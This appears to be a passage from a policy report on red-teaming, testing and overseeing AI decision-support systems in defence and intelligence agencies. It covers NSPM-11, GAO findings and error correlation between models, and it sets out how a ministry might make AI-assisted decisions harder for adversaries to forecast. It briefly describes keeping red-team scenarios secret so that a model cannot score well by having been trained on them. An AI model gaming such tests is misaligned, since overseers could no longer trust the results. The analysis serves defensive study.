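The comparison helps less with anticipation. A loyal officer whose habits are well known is still predictable, and so is a well-behaved model. An agency could satisfy every check that Graves suggests, and a foreign state with a good surrogate could still predict its model. Her proposals would help indirectly, because they include a record of which assessments a model influenced, which an agency would also need to measure how often people follow the model.

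### Results that expire or stay locked away

A red team tests one version of a system. If an exercise takes six weeks and the Pentagon meets its goal of fielding new models within 30 days of release, users may already have replaced the tested model by the time the exercise ends. One compromise is to keep a fixed set of scenarios that software can run overnight on every new version, and to hold a full exercise only when the answers change noticeably. The scenarios must stay secret from the supplier, or a new model might do well because it was trained on them.

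The documents change even when the model doesn't, so a calendar of retests is safer than waiting for the supplier to announce something.

A list of inputs that fool the system would help any adversary who stole it, especially if some of the flaws have no reliable repair, so the ministry has good reason to show it to very few people. But the supplier's engineers may need the list to fix the model, and other agencies may be using the same model. If a flaw shows up without secret documents, the ministry could send the supplier a similar, unclassified example. For flaws that appear only after fine-tuning on secret files, it would need engineers with clearances.

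Outsiders therefore see mostly totals. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published a rare look at ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools for surveillance, targeting and tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on six of the ten said their teams had found risks in operational use. Officials on three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

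Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some were at an early stage. Identifying a risk is also a good sign, since a team that looks for problems should find some. The staffing shortage is harder to excuse. The division that helps manage training on the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines had permission to fill ten posts in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026. The GAO thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest.

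### The June 2026 memorandum

The main American rules now come from National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. In it, the White House tells defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to make sure it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including those outside its intended use, which is close to what a red team tests.

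NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says this protects soldiers from losing a tool in wartime. The rule would also help testers, because a supplier couldn't secretly replace a model and invalidate earlier test results.

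The provisions on testing are looser than summaries of them suggest:

- Agencies are to form partnerships with willing companies, which "may" include joint red-team exercises. The stated purpose is to protect the companies' technology, including from distillation, and not to test an agency's own warning system.
- A plan for computing facilities should include an AI test range for national security uses, if there is money for it.
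- The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence must propose standard methods for testing AI, which White House officials review before any publication.
- Agencies are to start exchanging data and models across separately protected networks.

The exchanges could give other agencies a model that one agency has repaired after a good red-team exercise, but they could also spread a flaw to every agency that takes the model. CNAS recommends buying from at least two independent developers, partly so that one model can check another, and NSPM-11 also favours several suppliers. But models from different companies often share errors, so an agency would have to measure how often its two models fail together.

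Like NIST's taxonomy, these provisions do not cover an adversary who uses a public model to forecast a system's advice. The memorandum defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, and on an ordinary reading, forecasting compromises none of these. The agencies could still add a forecasting test to their standard methods, and the test range would be a good place to run it.

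NSPM-11 replaced National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. President Biden issued that memorandum, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), in October 2024. It put safety, security and governance frameworks alongside the use of AI for national security. An accompanying framework required agencies to assess and test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it afterwards and avoid certain uses. The Trump administration says earlier rules imposed "undue bureaucracy" and left agencies dependent on single suppliers.

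The administration has a reasonable case for moving quickly, since officials with poor tools may turn to commercial ones that no red team has checked for national security work. Supporters outside the government include Rocco, who, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the updated policies and the effort to recruit technical staff.

*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, objects that NSPM-11 pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The memorandum says that AI use must respect both, but also that it gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government. Someone wrongly flagged by an AI system would have to rely on some other law.

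CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* takes a position between these two. It supports the standard that systems be secure, tested before use, monitored while running and removable as soon as they go wrong. But it argues that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it, and that Congress should put the main elements into law. The call for legislation seems the strongest of the criticisms for red-teaming, because NSPM-11 replaced the previous president's memorandum in one sentence, and the next president could replace NSPM-11 the same way.

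### What came of the deadlines

Most of the tasks were due within 90 or 120 days, on 3 September and 3 October 2026.

| Due | Task | Public result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | No new version known |
| 3 September | Policy for governing AI in national security systems | None known |
| 3 September | Computing plan, including the test range | None known |
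| 3 September | Classified annex | Secret by design |
| 3 October | Partnerships with AI companies | Closer ties, but no announced joint red-team exercise |
| 3 October | Security baseline and standard test methods | None known |
| 3 October | Data and model exchanges | None known |

Agencies may have met the deadlines despite the blanks, since the test methods and the security baseline go through White House review first, and parts of them may stay secret. Because of the blanks, though, outsiders can't yet tell whether the methods cover adaptive attacks, the people who use the system, or forecasting.

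Several related measures did appear around those dates, including the Pentagon chief information officer's rules for AI-assisted software development, which took effect on 8 September. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that AI services for proprietary software must guarantee by contract that they won't share users' prompts or use them to train outside models, and must let the department audit their use. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. The rules cover writing software, not assessing troop movements, but with a similar record for decision-support systems, testers would know exactly which version a result applies to.

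The NSA planned to start a reorganisation in October that includes a mission centre for AI, with full operation expected in January 2027, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026). The CIA has opened an office to deal with companies. In mid-October, an official announced that the council of federal information security chiefs had formed a working group on governing AI security, according to MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*. None of these organisational changes is itself a test of an AI system.

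Under a voluntary accord with the White House, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These auditors could find faults that an agency using the models would inherit, but they work for the supplier and will probably never see the agency's fine-tuning, documents or users.

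### Laws, proposals and allies

Congress included three relevant requirements in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, and a president can't repeal them alone. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to create a standard framework for assessing AI models, through a team drawn from across the department. Section 1535 sets up a senior committee on policy for advanced AI. Section 6603 requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing AI before they buy it, including commercial models for classified use, so it most directly covers the analyst's tool in the border case. Testing before purchase would still miss any later changes in the tool's behaviour caused by fine-tuning and secret documents.

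Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to fund more testing now rather than wait for the Section 1533 framework. They propose simulated "military ranges" that put decision-support systems under time pressure and in crises that could easily escalate. Payne's results support testing under time pressure, since GPT-5.2 was restrained without a deadline and much less so with one. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want training for the commanders who rely on the systems, as well as for operators and technical staff.

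Their most contested proposal is to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support. This would make a named person accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force, and require careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further, arguing that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. Either change would bring targeting tools under much stricter rules. Both would probably exclude a program that only judges whether three brigades are on exercise, although an error in that judgment could start a war.

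Requiring an officer to review every target at every stage also takes away some of the speed for which the military bought the system. If commanders keep the same number of targets and the same deadlines, each review may shrink to the 20 seconds that the Israeli officer described. An exercise could test the reviewers by planting wrong targets in the list and counting how many they catch at different speeds.

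More legislation may follow. A Senate committee approved further rules in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the next defence act would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with the authority to run its own operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command would have a reason to be lenient in those tests, because it would also want the systems. In October it was still unclear whether the provision would be in the final act.

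America's allies have their own rules, most of them more general. In 2024, Britain's defence ministry issued a directive on dependable AI that covers risk assessment and testing. NATO's revised AI strategy, published the same year, calls for shared arrangements for testing and evaluating AI across the alliance. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so its testing requirements don't apply to a ministry's warning software.

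Shared testing would matter most where allies use the same software, as NATO and the United States do with the Maven Smart System. If an American red team found a way to mislead the system, telling every NATO member would let them fix the flaw or work around it, but many more people would then know the method and could leak it.

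## Making AI-supported decisions harder to anticipate

A ministry that finds its warning system easy to forecast can keep using it while making forecasts less reliable. It can vary which model answers or which response it chooses, use models that differ from the public versions, or change how officials work with the models. It should keep its red lines clear, since it wants rivals to anticipate those correctly.

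### Several models instead of one

Suppose the neighbour in the border case buys three models, and software picks one at random for each question. All three agree on 70 per cent of questions and split two to one on the rest. An adversary with copies of all three always forecasts the majority answer. That forecast is always right when the models agree and right two times in three when they split, so it is right 90 per cent of the time overall (0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3).

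An adversary with a copy of only one model does almost as well. Any two of the models agree on 80 per cent of questions (0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3), so the adversary's forecast is right 87 per cent of the time (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.8).

The ministry could instead have the three models vote. Voting can catch one model's mistakes, but an adversary with copies of all three can predict every result. The table assumes that each question has two possible answers, that the copies always give the same answers as the originals, and that the duty officer follows the AI either 95 or 70 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example.

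| The ministry's system | AI's answer forecast correctly | Officer's decision, if he follows the AI 95% of the time | Officer's decision, if he follows it 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, which the adversary has copied | 100% | 95% | 70% |
| Random pick from three, all copied | 90% | 86% | 66% |
| Random pick from three, one copied | 87% | 83% | 65% |
| Majority vote of three, all copied | 100% | 95% | 70% |

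Adding two models lowers the adversary's forecast of the officer's decision by at most nine points if the adversary copies all three. The forecast falls by 20 points or more if the officer follows the AI less often.

Recent measurements suggest that leading models share many of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. On one test the models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By the researchers' formula, the three models provided as much independent information as 1.4 unrelated ones (3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56)). Adding five small open-weight models to six leading ones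 raised the equivalent number of unrelated models from 1.9 to 3.8, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time.

Older models also made similar errors when forecasting real events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 questions. Part of that correlation comes from how it is measured, because two models that answered "50 per cent" every time would have perfectly correlated errors.

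Buying a model from another company doesn't guarantee much variety. Kim and colleagues found that when a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma model and a large Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes.

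A buyer could test how much models differ before signing contracts. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together, correcting for the characters each model used. Texts that share patterns compress better together. Pairs that differed more by this measure tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten other tests. In the most different pairs, agreement on wrong answers beyond chance was about half that in the most similar pairs. Differences in the answers' meaning did not show this relationship with shared errors. The overall relationship for the compression measure was modest, and the researchers didn't test whether choosing models this way improves a group of them.

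These studies count shared errors, but an adversary benefits from any answer the models share, right or wrong. Models seem to agree less in a crisis. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as students in four crisis exercises. Agreement among the models was 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models in pairs. In 27 of the 28 pairs, the models differed significantly in how far they would escalate, but in none did they differ significantly on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, because nearly every answer was no. Switching between models would therefore do more to hide a ministry's response to a border clash than its advice on proliferation.

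Having software pick among several models also can't hide a tendency they all share. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reports that in military scenarios, all the models tested accepted more risk when they were losing. In *The Prompt War* (2025), models differed in how readily they recommended military intervention, but public support and the chance of victory usually influenced all of them most. An adversary that knows this can make useful forecasts without knowing which model the software picked.

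Picking a model at random also reduces accuracy when some models are weaker. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reanalysed the answers of seven older models whose accuracy ranged from 63 to 95 per cent. A model picked at random from the seven would be right about 79 per cent of the time, 16 points below the best one. The most common answer was right 89 per cent of the time, still below the best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84 per cent and the best single model about 90. The ministry would also have to secure, adapt and red-team every model it used, though NSPM-11 already steers American agencies towards several suppliers.

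### Choosing at random among acceptable options

The ministry has more to gain from randomising its responses than from randomising its advice. It shouldn't decide at random whether three brigades mean an attack, but it may have several good ways to find out more, and it could choose among those at random.

Suppose staff rate three reconnaissance plans at 10, 9 and 8 out of 10. If the ministry always uses the best plan, an adversary that knows the ratings can predict its choice every time. If the ministry picks one of the three at random with equal odds, the average rating falls to 9 and the adversary is right a third of the time. If it picks the plans with odds of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, from best to worst, the average is 9.5 and the adversary's best guess is right 60 per cent of the time. Provided that the ratings are sound, the ministry can choose how much quality to give up to be less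 predictable.

The best-documented precedent is ARMOR, the Los Angeles airport system mentioned earlier, which police began using in August 2007 to schedule road checkpoints and dog patrols. Safety experts estimated how much harm an attack on each terminal would do. ARMOR then calculated the best odds for each patrol and used them to draw random schedules. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) explains that users could occasionally override a schedule to suit local conditions. Frequent overrides would have made the schedules easier to predict, because they would again have reflected the officers' own habits.

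Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) report in *AI for Social Impact* that the police kept using ARMOR for ten years and that seizures of guns and drugs rose after it arrived. This is encouraging, but the researchers helped build the system, and the rise in seizures may have had other causes. Attacks on airports are also too rare to show whether ARMOR prevented any. The US air marshals and Coast Guard adopted similar programs, and Coast Guard data showed that patrols became less predictable.

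The strongest evidence comes from fare dodging, which happens often enough to measure. In a 21-day test on the Los Angeles subway in 2013, patrols that used a game-theoretic schedule caught significantly more fare dodgers than ordinary patrols. An earlier version had failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers, so the researchers redesigned it to allow for such delays. A ministry's schedule would need to allow for similar disruptions in a crisis. Fare dodgers are much easier opponents than a foreign intelligence service, which might steal the schedule.

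Random choice makes decisions harder to audit, because auditors often check whether the same facts would lead to the same decision again. Language models already cause this problem. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question about escalation five times, all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, the model recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in some runs but not in others.

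Deliberate randomness can be easier to audit than this if a separate program selects the option at random. Staff would record the options, their ratings, the odds, the official who approved them and the random number used. An auditor could then reproduce the choice, and check that an option with 60 per cent odds was selected between about 50 and 70 times in 100 draws. The ministry would have to guard these records and generate each random number only when needed, so that someone who stole the records couldn't learn future choices.

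Lawyers would have to approve every option before the draw, since choosing at random does not excuse an unlawful act. Some choices cannot be left to chance. When a state bound by the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions can choose between military objectives offering a similar advantage, it must pick the one expected to endanger civilians least. Random selection is also politically risky, because if the plan rated 8 goes wrong, the minister will have to explain why nobody used the one rated 10.

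### Private adaptation and early access

Secret fine-tuning and fresh documents make a public model a worse stand-in for the government's version. Elbaum proposes giving the Pentagon new models before the public gets them. He wants to preserve an American lead in capability, but the delay would also temporarily leave adversaries without a public version to study.

The Pentagon's AI office would place liaison staff inside the leading AI companies to learn about new capabilities months before release. If the staff saw a major advance, the Pentagon would negotiate a period of exclusive use. The National Security Council would provide the legal authority to delay the public release, and the government would pay the company an "overmatch premium" for lost revenue. The Pentagon would then keep refining the model on new data faster than a rival could copy the public version.

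Elbaum cites as precedent an executive order that sets up voluntary federal access to some models up to 30 days before release. That is too short to stop adversaries from forecasting decisions. If the Pentagon needed 30 days to get a new model to its users, they would receive it the same day as the public. With three months of early access, they would have it for two months before an adversary could use it.

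Elbaum acknowledges that a company delayed by a few months could lose its market position and some of its staff, and that the delay could help rivals that face no such limits. He doesn't estimate the premium. If a new model brought in an extra $1 billion a month and the company released two or three a year, compensating it for three-month delays could cost $6 billion to $9 billion a year. Ordinary customers would wait longer for better tools, and some would switch to foreign suppliers. Companies that received the premium would also have an advantage over smaller competitors that didn't.

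Critics may also say that the head start is short, because a rival can begin copying a model within days of its release. Elbaum replies that companies release new models every four to six months, so the United States would have the next one by the time a rival finished copying. This is a reasonable argument that the United States would keep its lead in capability, but a weak argument that its AI-supported decisions would be hard to forecast, because an adversary can start testing a public model without copying it.

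Continued refinement on secret data would therefore protect against forecasting for longer than a head start would. But Elbaum himself says that the Pentagon's testing can't keep pace with AI updates, and warns of "unexpected behavioral drift". If the ministry refined its model every week, the model's own users might predict its behaviour no better than the adversary could.

### What officials can change

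Officials can form their own view before they see the model's output. In the border case, the analyst would write down her probability of an attack before opening the AI's draft, and the duty officer would write down his intended response before reading the recommendation. If this lowered the share of cases in which he follows the AI from 95 to 70 per cent, an adversary using a perfect copy of the model to predict his decisions would be 25 percentage points less accurate. However, this takes more time and leads to worse decisions whenever the AI is right and the officer no longer follows it.

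No published experiment seems to have tested this against an adversary's forecasts. Spiro offers indirect evidence from Metaculus, a forecasting website. On 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch, forecasters didn't measurably move towards the models' answers once Spiro allowed for everyone's movement towards the truth. But these were skilled forecasters, and the study could easily have missed a small effect. Spiro also found that, across five subjects, people's errors before ChatGPT already had a pattern similar to the models'. An analyst who thinks first may therefore reach the model's mistaken answer on her own.

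The crisis exercises also suggest that people are hard to forecast with a model. Solopova and colleagues found that the models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random guesses would have matched 17 to 33 per cent of the time, and the models hardly beat that in the second round. However, the participants were students rather than officials, and the researchers could compare only 45 of their second-round decisions.

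Standardising prompts could also limit what a stolen log reveals. A rule might require analysts to ask the same questions about every large troop movement, without stating which answer they expect. However, an adversary could more easily guess or steal a standard prompt and run it on a surrogate model, so the ministry could rotate several approved versions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that changing the prompt reliably made models' open-ended answers more varied. But if rewording the question changes the answer from "exercise" to "attack", the analyst needs to investigate the disagreement rather than accept it as a way to be less predictable.

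A defender can also send decoy signals, which are visible reactions unrelated to its real alert level, such as a reconnaissance flight on a quiet day. In the earlier search for one threshold among 64, lowering the match rate from 95 to 80 per cent raised the minimum number of probes from 9 to 22. The neighbour could lower the rate this much by showing the opposite reaction one time in six (0.95 × 5/6 + 0.05 × 1/6 = 0.8).

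There is no public evidence that a ministry has used decoys to protect an AI system. Decoys use up fuel and tire crews, and they may also mislead allies who don't know about them. Hiding a real alert can delay preparations, and staging a large false one could frighten a nervous rival into striking first. Small staged reactions on quiet days are safer, though they would mislead an adversary less.

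Varying a procedure can have much the same effect. The neighbour could secretly draw an alert threshold of three or four brigades each day, with equal odds, instead of always using four. Three brigades would then trigger an alert half the time. The draw should not include five, because the neighbour would then miss some of the forces it now catches. The drawback is more alerts over harmless exercises.

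An officer's discretion can hide the pattern in the AI's recommendations, but it can also introduce a new pattern. If the officer rejects the AI's advice on every night shift and never during the day, an adversary that knows this and has a perfect copy of the AI can forecast every decision.

Officials' discretion to disagree with the AI probably hinders an adversary that has studied only the model, but helps one that has watched the same official for years. Rotating duty officers would make one person's habits less useful to an adversary, but might also make decisions less consistent. The ministry can also search its own records for these habits. If a simple rule, such as one based on the time of day or the number of brigades, explains most of an officer's disagreements with the AI, an adversary may be able to find that rule too.
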